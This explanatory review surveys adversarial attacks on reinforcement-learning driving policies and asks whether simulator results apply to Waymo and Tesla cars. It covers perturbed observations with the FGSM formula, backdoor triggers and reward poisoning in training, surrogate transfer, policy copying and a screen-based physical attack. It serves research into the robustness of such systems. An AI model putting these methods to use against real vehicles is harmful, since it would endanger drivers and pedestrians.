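# Adversarial attacks on reinforcement-learning driving agents and how far they apply to real cars

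## Reinforcement-learning drivers, attacks on them, and the step from simulator to road

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more reward over time. In driving, this training produces a policy, a function that takes in what the car observes and outputs driving commands such as a steering angle and a speed. An adversarial attack on a driving policy is a deliberate change to the policy's inputs, its training or the car's surroundings, intended to make the car drive badly.

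Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, date the first attacks on RL policies to 2017 and trace them to older attacks on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories such as spam and legitimate mail. Since then, researchers have made RL driving agents leave their lanes and collide, mostly in simulators. In a simulator, researchers can see and alter the exact image that reaches the policy and repeat a run as often as their computer allows, which a stranger at the roadside cannot do. A crash in simulation therefore doesn't establish whether anyone could cause the same crash on a road, and the answer may differ between kinds of attack.

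### A car that learns to keep its lane

Lane keeping, or staying between two lane markings, is simple enough to show all the parts of an RL driver. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught it to a real car, a modified two-seat electric Renault Twizy. They presented this as the first use of deep RL (RL with a neural network as the policy) on a full-sized autonomous vehicle.

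At every step the world is in some state, which includes the car's position, direction and speed and how the road bends ahead. The policy receives only an observation of this state, which in this car consisted of one image from a forward-facing camera, the measured speed and the steering angle. From these the policy computed an action, which consisted of a steering value between −1 and 1 and a target speed in km/h. The car moved, a new state followed, and the training program recorded a reward equal to the forward speed. When the safety driver took over, the episode ended and the program recorded no more reward.

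Other lane-keeping studies almost always base the reward on the distance from the centre line, according to the *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Kendall and colleagues rejected that choice, arguing that a hand-made reward can only be as good as its designer's intuition.

The reward of a single step is a poor guide to good driving, since a fast car heading for the ditch earns well until it gets there. RL therefore aims at the discounted return, the sum of all later rewards, in which distant rewards count for less:

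G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1, and Kendall and colleagues used 0.9. Suppose, for simplicity, that the car earns 1 point for each step in its lane. If it leaves the lane after three steps, its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If it never leaves, the return approaches 10.

The value of a state, V(s), is the average return from following a policy from that state onwards. Q(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Q can be learned because, on average, the current Q equals the reward just received plus γ times the Q of the next step. Kendall and colleagues trained two networks side by side. The critic estimated Q, and training reduced the error in that equation over recorded steps. The actor was the policy itself, and training moved it towards the actions with the highest estimated Q. Random noise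 added to the commands made the car try manoeuvres that it would otherwise have missed.

The test road was a 250-metre stretch of private road, and an episode ended if the car went faster than 10 km/h. When the car drove straight ahead at constant speed, the safety driver had to intervene 11 times. With a policy that learned from raw camera pixels, the safety driver intervened once, after 35 training episodes and 37 minutes. A version that first compressed the image into a short code needed no interventions after 11 episodes and 15 minutes. These results show that RL can steer a real car at very low speed on a road with no traffic or junctions.

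Kendall's policy is end-to-end, meaning that a single network turns the camera image into steering. The other common design is modular. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of 53 papers on the security of the AI components in self-driving cars, describes the usual modules. Perception detects lanes, vehicles and traffic lights, localisation finds the car's own position, prediction estimates where other road users will go, and planning chooses a trajectory, which a controller turns into steering and braking. An RL policy can be used for planning alone, in which case it observes a short list of numbers instead of an image. Some of the lane-keeping studies in the 2020 survey give the policy the car's true position and angle in the lane, and the survey's car-following studies use only the car's speed, the difference in speed to the car ahead, and the gap between them.

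Paint on the road can act directly on an end-to-end policy. Demontis and colleagues point out that a corrupted observation disrupts perception and planning together in such a policy. Against an RL planner, the same paint must first cause a separate perception module to output the wrong lane position, and the rest of the system must not reject that output. Engineers can also add fixed safety rules more easily to a modular car, which is one reason Shen and colleagues give for why the industry preferred that design at the time.

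### What an attacker may change, when, and why

Demontis and colleagues sort attacks by the part of the RL loop that the attacker alters. Applied to the lane-keeping car, their categories look like this (they count hostile vehicles as part of the environment, but such vehicles call for quite different powers from a tin of paint, so they have a row to themselves):

| What the attacker changes | Example in the lane-keeping car | When |
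|---|---|---|
| Observations | Altered pixels in the camera image, or a false speed reading | Driving or training |
| Environment | Marks on the road surface, an object on the verge | Driving or training |
| Other agents | A nearby car that swerves or brakes to provoke an error | Driving or training |
| Actions | A different steering command on its way to the motor | Driving or training |
| Rewards | Extra points for drifting to the right | Training only |

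Most attacks on a trained policy aim to lower its return. In a common form, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to each observation o, so the policy acts on o + δ. The attacker searches for the δ that lowers the return most while keeping ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, a limit that makes the change harder to notice.

But an attack can lower the return without making the car dangerous. Kendall and colleagues rewarded forward speed, so an attack that brought their car to a gentle halt would cut the return to almost nothing and hurt nobody. Some attackers instead try to force the car into a state they chose in advance, such as the oncoming lane or, in an example from Demontis and colleagues, a dead end. This is usually a better model of someone who wants a crash, and for the same reason a collision rate is more informative than a drop in reward.

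An attacker with access to training can corrupt what a driving agent learns. In a backdoor attack, the car drives normally until a chosen trigger appears; Demontis and colleagues give the example of a stop sign with a yellow sticker. Targeted poisoning needs no trigger and makes the car drive badly only in certain situations, so it might take every roundabout wrongly but drive well everywhere else. Cruder attacks teach a generally wrong policy, for instance by rewarding driving on the left in a country that drives on the right, or prevent the policy from learning anything useful. Demontis and colleagues also found one study that aimed instead to copy a policy by watching what it does. An attacker can use such a copy as a surrogate for the original when preparing further attacks.

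A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, with full access to the policy's internals, to black-box, where only its behaviour is visible. Two papers may report the same number of crashes under threat models so different that the numbers are barely comparable.

### Six conditions for harm on a road

Suppose a paper reports that an attack made an RL driver crash in a simulator, and a reader concludes that someone could do this to a car on the street. That conclusion needs all of the following:

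1. The car runs a policy that came out of RL training, and the policy has real control over its movement.
2. The attacker knows enough about the policy to work out a change that misleads it.
3. The attacker can make that change, with the access and equipment that the attacker actually has.
4. The change still works under physical conditions such as distance, viewing angle, weather and sensor noise.
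5. The policy's wrong output leads to harm, in spite of later corrections, other safety systems and any human driver.
6. The attacker would choose this method over simpler ones with the same result.

The probability that all six conditions hold is the product of each condition's probability, given that the earlier ones hold. Nobody has measured these probabilities, but if each were 0.8, the product would be 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. An attack that is likely to meet each condition taken alone would therefore still be more likely than not to fail at least one. If one probability were 0.1 and the other five stayed at 0.8, the product would drop to about 0.03, and raising the other five would hardly change it. The product also describes only one attack on one kind of car. A persistent attacker who can try several methods has a better chance than any single method suggests.

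A change has to work under physical conditions because of a gap that Shen and colleagues describe between the AI component and the world. An attacker may know exactly which pixels to alter, but on a road the available tools are stickers, paint and beams of light. Finding a physical object that produces the desired pixels is itself a hard problem. The object also has to mislead the policy for long enough as the car approaches, and a mark that fills a tenth of the image from three metres away covers only a few pixels from thirty metres.

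Shen and colleagues describe a second gap, between an error in a component and harm to the vehicle. If a detector misses an object far ahead, the car may still have time to brake, and a tracking module may keep tracking the object through a few missed frames. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that earlier studies of physical attacks meant to hide objects from a car's detector all measured success by detection errors in individual frames, never by how the whole driving system responded.

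Both works deal mainly with perception modules. More than 86% of the papers that Shen and colleagues collected target perception, and none studies prediction or planning, so their findings apply to RL policies only by analogy. An end-to-end policy has no separate tracker to smooth over a bad frame, but it gets a new observation at the next step and with it a chance to steer back. A car at 20 metres per second that points two degrees off course moves about 7 centimetres sideways in a tenth of a second, which is harmless. After two seconds it has moved 1.4 metres, enough to put its wheels over the line in a lane of ordinary width. The attacker usually has to keep the policy wrong for some time, so a closed-loop test, in which the policy's actions change its next observations, is much more informative than counting wrong steering angles on recorded images.

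Simpler ways to cause the same failure are the easiest thing for attack papers to overlook. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) discusses them for the most popular example in the field, a stop sign with small, carefully computed alterations. An attacker who wants cars to run the junction can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, works from every angle and in any light, and defeats any sign detector. Signs also blow down, so the designers of self-driving cars must prepare for missing signs whether or not attackers exist. Similarly, someone who wants the lane-keeping car off the road could cover the markings or leave an obstacle on the bend.

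This argument is strong for one attacker at one junction but weaker where a single discovery can be reused many times. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, partly dissents, listing other factors that matter for security: whether errors are easy to find, whether many models share them, and whether an attacker can repeat them reliably. A fallen sign affects one place and people soon notice it, whereas a pattern that misled every car with the same software could appear in many places and might look like ordinary graffiti. Whether such a pattern exists depends on the earlier conditions, above all what the attacker knows and how well the effect transfers from one policy to another.

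### What researchers have tested

Demontis and colleagues first published their survey of attacks on RL and defences against them in December 2022. The third version, dated 26 September 2025, covers 86 studies. Its table of attacks tested on driving tasks has 14 entries from 13 papers, and ten of the entries are attacks on end-to-end policies.

Four of the entries alter sensor data. In one of these, Fan and colleagues attack only at selected moments, and *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) describes their few well-timed changes as about as effective as continuous interference. Three entries alter the scene, two with patterns on the road surface and one with an added object. Three interfere with training, through the rewards or through the positions and behaviour of cars. Two more, from a single paper, target groups of cooperating vehicles, one to cause collisions and the other to slow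 traffic. The last two target systems other than drivers. In one, colluding vehicles deceive RL-controlled traffic signals with false reports, and the other attacks a system that allocates radio capacity among connected vehicles.

Demontis and colleagues write that only a few of these studies consider physically feasible actions. They cite two, by Boloor and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues, both of which use painted patterns. A third study in their table may also qualify. It is by Buddareddygari and colleagues and uses an added object, which *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* describes as a static physical patch that steers the victim towards a chosen state. Attacks that work through the movements of another car could also be counted, since any driver can swerve. The total depends on which attacks are counted, but even three papers out of 13 is a small share, and "physically feasible"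 means only that the action is possible in principle. Demontis and colleagues note that most of the attacks have never been tested on a real car, and they suggest cost as the likely reason. None of the defences has been tested on a real car either.

Their list of what the studies leave out is more useful than the count, because most items on it belong to one of the six conditions. Sensor noise, calibration errors, weather, lighting and the state of the road surface determine whether a change survives outside the simulator. System delays and computation time determine whether the attacker can make the change at all, since a perturbation is useless if it arrives after the car has moved on. Most of the driving entries are also sequential, so the attacker must know or predict what happens before or after the moment of attack. Only a minority of the attacks work in a realistic black-box setting,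 and researchers have hardly examined whether an attack on one driving model also works on another.

Demontis and colleagues criticize the lack of tests, but they did not show that the attacks fail on a road. Some of the factors missing from the experiments could even help an attacker, as when low sun or worn markings have already brought the policy close to an error. Better simulators would reduce the uncertainty somewhat. CARLA, the open-source street simulator used in many of these experiments, simplifies both the sensors and the motion of the vehicle, and Demontis and colleagues want tests with real hardware alongside it. *Safety and Security of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a University of Waterloo thesis, describes training policies in simple simulators such as SUMO, which models traffic without rendering images, and then refining them in a new simulator with more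 realistic vehicle dynamics. That may reduce the difference between simulated and real driving, but the attacker's access to the car remains an assumption in any simulator.

Recent work has the same limitation. In *STA*, Xiong and Chang (2026) attack a driving policy by replacing current data from either the camera or the car's numerical readings with data from a few steps earlier. All the data is genuine, but the two sources no longer describe the same moment. A second RL agent learns when to intervene and which source to delay, using a limited number of interventions. Against a driver trained with PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, the attack caused more than twice the collision rate of the strongest earlier method, with 17.8% fewer attempts. Xiong and Chang call their constraints realistic, and this is supported by the limit on interventions and the attacker's inability to see inside the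 policy. But the attacker must still see each observation, know what the policy would have done with it, and hold back data between the sensor and the policy. An experimenter can do all this in the CARLA simulator, where Xiong and Chang ran all their experiments, but an attacker on a road would need access to the car's internal data traffic.

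## How far cars on the road are driven by reinforcement learning

Waymo and Tesla both say that they use RL to train the systems that drive their cars. Neither company describes a policy that learned to drive by trial and error alone, like the one in Kendall and colleagues' Renault. The first of the six conditions is that the car's policy came out of RL training. A Waymo taxi or a recent Tesla almost certainly meets it if any RL stage counts, but neither company has published enough to show that its cars meet it if the policy must have learned most of its driving from rewards.

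The strict reading matters more for some attacks than for others. Once training ends, an RL policy is a neural network with fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and so is a network that learned by copying people. An attacker who alters a camera image to change the steering faces a network with fixed weights in either case, but an attacker who wants to corrupt rewards needs a training process that uses them.

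### Four uses of RL

When a policy learns only by trial and error, its reward alone defines good driving, so anyone who corrupts the reward can change everything the policy does. Such policies can also drive awkwardly. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained one for comparison in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a study led by Waymo researchers, and the policy swerved and accelerated abruptly.

A company with many recordings of human driving has little reason to train a policy without them. It can use imitation learning, which isn't RL and trains a policy to repeat what the human drivers did. Imitation learning was enough to put a learned planner into a real Waymo car by 2018. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found in *ChauffeurNet* that plain copying failed even with 30 million examples. They then altered the recorded paths to create collisions and departures from the road, and penalised the planner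 for these.

Lu and colleagues instead refined imitation with RL. Their training looks for the policy π that maximises a sum of two terms:

E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …] + λ · E[log π(a|s)]

The first term is the expected discounted return. In the second, π(a|s) is the probability the policy assigns to the action a that a human driver took in state s, and λ sets the weight of imitation. Both terms guide the policy where recordings are plentiful, but the reward dominates in rare situations because there is little to copy.

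Their reward covers only safety. Its collision part is min(d − 1, 0), where d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, so it is zero at one metre or more, −0.6 at 40 centimetres and −1 at contact. A similar penalty begins one metre inside the edge of the road. A car parked with enough space around it earns the highest reward, and only the imitation term makes it drive anywhere. An attack that only stopped this car in a safe place would therefore not lower its return, although the same attack would lower the return of Kendall's car.

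Lu and colleagues used more than 100,000 miles of driving recorded in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. On the hardest test segments, combining imitation with RL led to over 38% fewer failures (collisions or departures from the road) than imitation alone. They argue that RL helps because the policy experiences the results of its own actions during training. This could also help under attack, since an attacker may push the car into positions that are rare in recordings of careful human drivers. But the tests simulated difficult ordinary traffic, in which other road users replayed their recorded movements and did not react to the car or try to trap it.

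When RL only refines a model already trained on recorded driving, the recordings limit what a corrupted reward can teach it in common situations, but an attacker who can reach the training process can also corrupt the recordings. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents an Nvidia model that reasons about a scene and predicts driving actions, and it also leaves RL until last. Training first improves the model's general understanding of driving images, then teaches it to produce actions, and finally uses RL to strengthen its reasoning and align its outputs. A published training method doesn't show that any particular car on sale runs the resulting model, but if the maker also publishes the weights, attackers can study the exact network.

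Self-play needs no examples of human driving. Many copies of one policy share a simulated road, and the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves. An attacker therefore faces a policy that may have trained only with agents much like itself.

Finally, engineers can use RL to generate tests and for nothing else. They might give an RL agent control of a simulated truck and reward it for near-misses with a driving system that contains no RL. Xiong and Chang's second agent, which learned when to delay sensor data, does much the same job for an attacker. A car with such a driving system would have no RL policy to attack. Someone who corrupted the test generator's reward could hide the driving system's faults from its engineers but would not add new ones. A company that says it uses RL in simulation could mean only this kind of testing.

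### Waymo and Tesla

Demontis and colleagues write in their survey that Waymo and Tesla use RL in their self-driving cars, citing only *Analysis of Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jebessa, Olana and colleagues, 2022). A five-page conference paper from 2022 is weak evidence for a claim about two companies' current products. They also confuse RL with imitation learning elsewhere in the survey, where the two works they cite for end-to-end driving by an RL model both have "imitation" in their titles. The companies' own publications are better evidence, and they support a narrower claim.

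Waymo states in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that it trains its Driver, the system that controls the car, by RL in a simulator, so it uses RL for more than generating tests. A second learned system, the Critic, evaluates the driving. RL is only part of the training, because Waymo also uses the Critic to flag poor driving on real roads, then creates better alternatives and adds them to the training data.

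Waymo's largest models are too big to run in a car, so it trains smaller "student" models to reproduce the behaviour of large "teacher" models, which is called distillation. The company doesn't specify whether RL adjusts the teacher, the student or both. If it adjusts only the teacher, the network in the car learned by imitation, copying an RL-trained model instead of a person. An attacker who corrupted the reward would then affect the car only if the student copied the resulting faults.

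By August 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The total includes miles driven by earlier versions of the software, so it doesn't measure how far RL-trained policies have driven. The same post lists RL among the techniques used in a separate onboard layer that checks each proposed trajectory. A Waymo car may therefore use RL both to propose trajectories and to check them.

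Tesla has disclosed less, and mostly in release notes. Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions* reprints the notes for version 14.3 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-supervised system. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026) dates the launch to early April 2026. Tesla says in the notes that it "upgraded" the RL stage of the FSD network's training, which implies that training already included RL. To improve the car's handling of small animals, Tesla focused RL on harder examples and added rewards for proactive safety. For complicated traffic lights, it used hard RL examples from customers' cars. Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026) shows that Tesla kept the general statement about RL in the notes for version 14.3.4, released on 15 June.

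The word "stage" suggests that RL refines a network already trained on other data, most likely recordings from customers' cars. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, stressed the importance of such recordings in a talk at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in June 2026. He said about 1.3 million Teslas are capable of supervised self-driving, according to a Chinese account of the talk, *特斯拉CVPR 2026 演讲全文和详解* (天天值得买, 2026). Fewer can run version 14.3, which requires the newer of Tesla's onboard computers. All of these cars require a human driver to stay attentive.

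Tesla's driverless cars are harder to judge. The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, entered service in Austin in September 2026, and by 22 September Tesla had registered 476 robotaxis in Texas, according to 钛媒体's *让人类交出方向盘*. Version 15 of FSD, which reached early-access users in November, shares a vision encoder (the part of the network that processes images) with the robotaxi. Tesla trained this encoder on millions of internet videos, according to UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15*. The robotaxi's policy has probably also gone through RL, but the shared encoder doesn't prove it. Tesla also claims 25 times better results on critical interventions, when a human must step in to prevent something serious. Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, points out that the company gave no baseline. Interventions in normal traffic also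 don't measure resistance to attack.

What Waymo and Tesla disclose is not evidence about other manufacturers, in China or elsewhere, whose cars may have learned quite differently.

### Self-play and real sensors

The best-known self-play driver is Gigaflow, which researchers at Apple presented in 2025. In a long simulated test, it drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the approach, with the longer-term goal of deploying it in Tartu, Estonia. The resulting policies did not match Gigaflow's performance, but the researchers had made major changes to the training, so this is only weak evidence against the original figure.

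Gigaflow's policy receives exact information from the simulator's memory rather than images. *Pictura* (2026) describes this information as a state that hardly any onboard sensors could supply. An attack on pixels therefore can't affect the policy until engineers add a perception module, which they would need to put the policy in a real car.

A hostile driver can attack a self-driving car without access to its perception system, and policies trained by self-play may be vulnerable to this. According to *SHRED* (2026), Gigaflow's agents all follow the same model of motion, choose goals in the same way, and differ mainly in the settings fed into one shared network. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to using self-play policies on real roads, since they may act unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people. If ordinary human driving is unfamiliar to such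 a policy, deliberately hostile driving probably is too. However, Gigaflow's training varied the simulated conditions at random, and *TerraZero* (2026) credits it with producing policies that cope with unfamiliar conditions, although all of Gigaflow's maps were synthetic.

Researchers are now trying to extend self-play to driving from camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) introduces Gigapixel, a simulator that renders lanes, traffic lights, and vehicles drawn as boxes. The paper's premise is that a policy can learn robust driving from these images without photorealism. *SHRED* also describes TerraTransfer, which aligns a self-play policy with a vision network already trained on images. In a car built that way, paint on the road would first affect the vision network, which was not trained by self-play. An attack might therefore succeed without exploiting anything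 specific to RL.

### Attack victims beside commercial cars

The table sets the driver that Xiong and Chang attacked beside the Waymo research planner and the two commercial systems.

| System | What it receives | How it learned | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and Chang's victim | Camera images and numerical readings in CARLA | RL with PPO | Driving commands in a simulator |
| Planner of Lu and colleagues | Vehicle positions, road layout, traffic lights and route, from a perception system | Imitation and RL together | Steering and acceleration in a simulator |
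| Waymo Driver | Cameras, LiDAR, radar and detailed maps | RL in simulation, data from real driving, distillation | A trajectory that a separate layer checks |
| Tesla FSD | Seven cameras, navigation, the car's motion and sound | Recordings from customers' cars, with an RL stage | Steering and acceleration |

Tesla's system takes in far more data than Kendall's Renault, which acted on one image at a time. In his talk, Elluswamy counted seven cameras with 5 million pixels each, 36 frames per second and 30 seconds of history, divided into blocks of 5 × 5 pixels. That makes about 1.5 billion blocks. He gave the total input as roughly 2 billion tokens, or units of data, and the output as two tokens, one for steering and one for acceleration.

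Seven cameras recording 36 frames per second produce 7,560 images in 30 seconds. An attacker who alters one image changes about 0.013% of that visual input, although the newest images probably matter far more than old ones. A mark painted on the road that stays in view for three seconds appears in 108 frames from each camera that captures it. A long memory may therefore protect a car against brief changes to its sensor data but do little against objects that stay in place.

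Waymo's extra sensors also protect against some attacks better than others. LiDAR measures the shape of the surroundings, so a flat printed pattern that looks like an obstacle to a camera should not have an obstacle's shape in the LiDAR data. But Waymo relies on cameras to read street signs and the colours of traffic lights, and LiDAR helps less with these tasks. Waymo's cars could use their detailed maps to reject a false lane marking, unless they mistook it for a recent change to the road.

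The two designs also differ in what lies between sensors and steering. Tesla's network is end-to-end. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Thirumalai calls competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems a risk, though he is judging rivals. Waymo's own network passes on both explicit lists of objects and learned internal signals that people can't readily interpret. An altered image could therefore affect the planned path through those signals even if the list of objects stays correct.

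Tesla responds to the objection that its network is a black box by having it predict objects, road edges and reasons for its decisions alongside each action. These predictions help people inspect the network, but it can give a readable explanation and still choose the wrong action. Tesla's cars also carry two computers that check each other. This protects against a hardware failure, but if both run the same network on the same altered images, they will presumably make the same mistake and the check will miss it.

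Waymo's two posts and Tesla's release notes don't give the number of parameters, the RL algorithm or the full reward function. Without the parameter count and algorithm, outsiders can't judge how closely a victim agent trained with PPO in CARLA resembles the network in either company's cars. Most published attacks try to lower the agent's return, which an attacker can't calculate without the reward function. The attacker would instead have to try to cause an outcome visible from outside, such as a collision or a lane departure.

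## What an attacker must know about the driving policy

The most direct way to compute an attack requires the weights of the driving network, which Waymo and Tesla don't publish for their cars. With the weights, an attacker can calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the steering, then change every pixel slightly in the harmful direction at once. Otherwise, the attacker has to learn the harmful directions from another network or find them by trial and error on the car itself.

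### What white-box, gray-box and black-box mean

A white-box attacker knows the policy's architecture, weights, reward function and training algorithm. Demontis and colleagues consider this level of knowledge unrealistic in practice but useful as a worst-case test. A black-box attacker knows none of these and can observe only the policy's inputs and outputs.

Gray-box covers everything between white-box and black-box, and researchers use the term for quite different attackers. Demontis and colleagues give the example of someone who sees states and rewards but doesn't know the training algorithm. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025), a study of robots trained by imitation, the gray-box attacker knows the algorithm but lacks the weights. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an attacker who has the weights, or a model that behaves similarly, but can't see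 the car's live outputs or its planned route.

These labels mostly describe knowledge of the policy. An attack on a car also depends on the car's other software, such as the controller that carries out the policy's output and any rules that can override it. The driving models that Sun and colleagues attacked predict a series of future positions, which a conventional controller converts into steering and acceleration. Someone who knew only the model could predict those positions, but not exactly how the car would move.

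The attacker may also need to know the car's current state, including its sensor readings, speed and heading. RL papers often assume the attacker has this knowledge, even when they call an attack black-box. The attacks in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) don't require the policy's weights or its training environment, but the attacker must intercept the states that the agent receives. Xiong and Chang's attacker also sees every observation. On a road, the current state could be harder to obtain than the weights, because an attacker can copy the weights once and study them later but must read the state from a moving car before it goes out of date.

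In an attack by Sun and colleagues, the attacker drives ahead of the victim, shows computed patterns on a screen at the back of the attacker's vehicle, and watches the victim's response through a rear-facing camera. If the victim turns too little, the attacker switches to a pattern that causes a stronger turn. This feedback makes up for some of the knowledge the attacker lacks.

### How an attack transfers

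An attack transfers when a change computed on one model also misleads another. The attacker first obtains a surrogate by training a policy for the same task, downloading one or copying the target's behaviour. An early example is *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017), in which the attacker trained a second network on the target's own observations. Because the attacker has the surrogate's weights, white-box methods work on it. One of the simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

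o′ = o + ε · sign(∇ₒL)

L is an error that grows as the surrogate departs from its normal action. The sign of the gradient ∇ₒL at each pixel shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel increases L. The formula moves every pixel by ε in that direction. The attacker then presents o′ to the target and hopes that the target's gradient has mostly the same signs.

An attack weakens when the attacker's surrogate, the model used in place of the real driving policy, only partly matches that policy. Suppose the policy's steering value, which runs from −1 to 1, is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in the right direction moves the steering by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the surrogate's weights match the policy's in sign for only 75% of the pixels, the other 25% push the wrong way and the steering moves by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.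 At 50% agreement the two groups cancel out, and the attack is no better than random noise. Real networks aren't linear, and the agreement differs from image to image, but partial agreement weakens an attack on them for the same reason.

Separately trained policies can agree at all because the same task requires similar information from an image. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, measured this in models that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. They compared visual features, the numbers that a network computes from an image before it chooses an action. A single linear map from the surrogate's features explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features. If such a map always leaves only a limited error, then

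change in target's features ≥ σ × change in surrogate's features − e

where σ is the smallest factor by which the map can stretch a change, and e is the most that the unexplained part can shift. The bound guarantees nothing useful if σ is close to zero, and a change in features doesn't always change the action.

Lu and colleagues computed a pattern on a public model and tested it on other models in simulation. It reduced the task success of a closely related model from 98% to 6%, but that of variants tuned separately for different groups of tasks only from 97% to 44%. When the pattern came from a model trained on recordings of real robots instead of simulated ones, the closely related model still succeeded at about 40% of its tasks and the variants at about 62%. None of these models learned mainly by RL.

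### How much success falls

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) reports that, in tests on computer games, attacks on RL policies worked best with full access to the target, less well when computed on a policy trained by the same algorithm from a different random start, and least well when computed on a policy trained by a different algorithm. Even attacks computed across algorithms considerably reduced the score in most games. Attacks with a limit on the total change, which allows an attacker to alter a few pixels strongly, were an exception and worked nearly as well across algorithms as with full access.

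Attacks can transfer much better from one policy to another than in the opposite direction. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) reports tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Of the states found to mislead a policy trained with PPO, 98% also misled a policy trained with A2C, another RL algorithm. Of the states found to mislead the A2C policy, 13% also misled the PPO policy. An attacker who can't test on the target can't easily tell which result to expect.

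*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports that attacks learned from recordings of a different, independently trained policy for the same simulated task worked about as well as attacks learned from the target's own recordings. Over 11 pairs of policies, the median safety cost was 1.03 times that of attacks based on the target's recordings. But even those attacks beat random interference in only 19 of 33 comparisons, so they had little advantage to lose. The experiments also don't cover transfer between tasks or between robots that move differently. Someone who trains a surrogate in a simple simulator to attack a real car needs the attack to transfer between vehicles that move differently.

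In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, which studied robots trained by imitation, attacks also generally transferred best when the attacker knew the algorithm. When an attack computed for one algorithm was used on a robot trained with another, the robot still succeeded in 99% of attempts at the simplest of three tasks, but in only 47% at the hardest.

The closest evidence for driving comes from Sun and colleagues, although the models they attacked also learned by imitation. They computed patterns on one version of TCP, a camera-based driving model, and tried them in CARLA on two other versions with the same type of image-processing network but different later layers. They report 100% compliance with the attacker's route, but only one of the two versions complied fully. The other followed the attacker's route for 100%, 89%, 100% and 79% of its length on the four test routes. The result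 is still strong, but the models are so similar that the test resembles an attack on a car after a software update, as Sun and colleagues intended, more than an attack on a car whose software the attacker has never seen.

There is less evidence on whether attacks transfer when they don't depend on computed pixels. *Challenger* (2025) selects generated scenes in which one driving model fails and tests them on three others, but it counts a scene as transferable if another model collides in even one sample of it. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses hostile agents that share the victim's surroundings, leaves transfer between training algorithms to future work.

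### Copying a policy by watching it

If no suitable surrogate exists, an attacker can try to build one from the target's behaviour. Behzadan and Hsu copied RL policies in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019), although Chen, Guo and colleagues later presented their own method as the first for RL in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020).

Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who sees the target's states and actions but doesn't know which algorithm trained it. To identify the algorithm, they trained 50 policies with each of five candidate algorithms, recorded what the policies did, and trained a classifier to recognise the algorithm from a sequence of 200 actions. The classifier was right 82% of the time on Cart-Pole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, compared with 20% for random guessing.

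They then used imitation learning to train a copy of the target policy alongside a second network that learned to distinguish the copy's behaviour from the target's. Training adjusted the copy until the second network could no longer do this reliably. A copy of a PPO policy earned the same reward as the original, and its action probabilities were almost identical in 97% of states. When they used PPO to copy a policy trained with a different algorithm, the copy never reached the original's reward.

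Chen and colleagues also tested attacks on policies that play the game Pong. Attacks computed on copies of the target policy transferred to it better than attacks computed on ordinary policies trained with other algorithms. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from copying, because the difference in algorithm may also have contributed.

Behzadan and Hsu measured how many recorded steps of a policy an attacker needs to build a useful copy. For a Cart-Pole policy trained with the RL algorithm DQN, input changes computed on a copy built from 5,000 steps altered the original's action about 175 times in a 500-step episode. With 1,000 steps, the count fell to about 3. For a PPO policy, the counts were 174 with 5,000 steps and 75 with 1,000, so it was easier to attack when the attacker had less data.

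Rough copies were much more useful for planning attacks. In a separate experiment, Behzadan and Hsu used the copies only to decide when to interfere and which wrong action to cause, and assumed that every interference would succeed. An average of 6 to 11 interferences per episode removed nearly all of the target's reward, even with copies based on 1,000 steps. A rough copy may be enough to find when a car is most vulnerable, but not to compute the pixel changes needed to exploit that.

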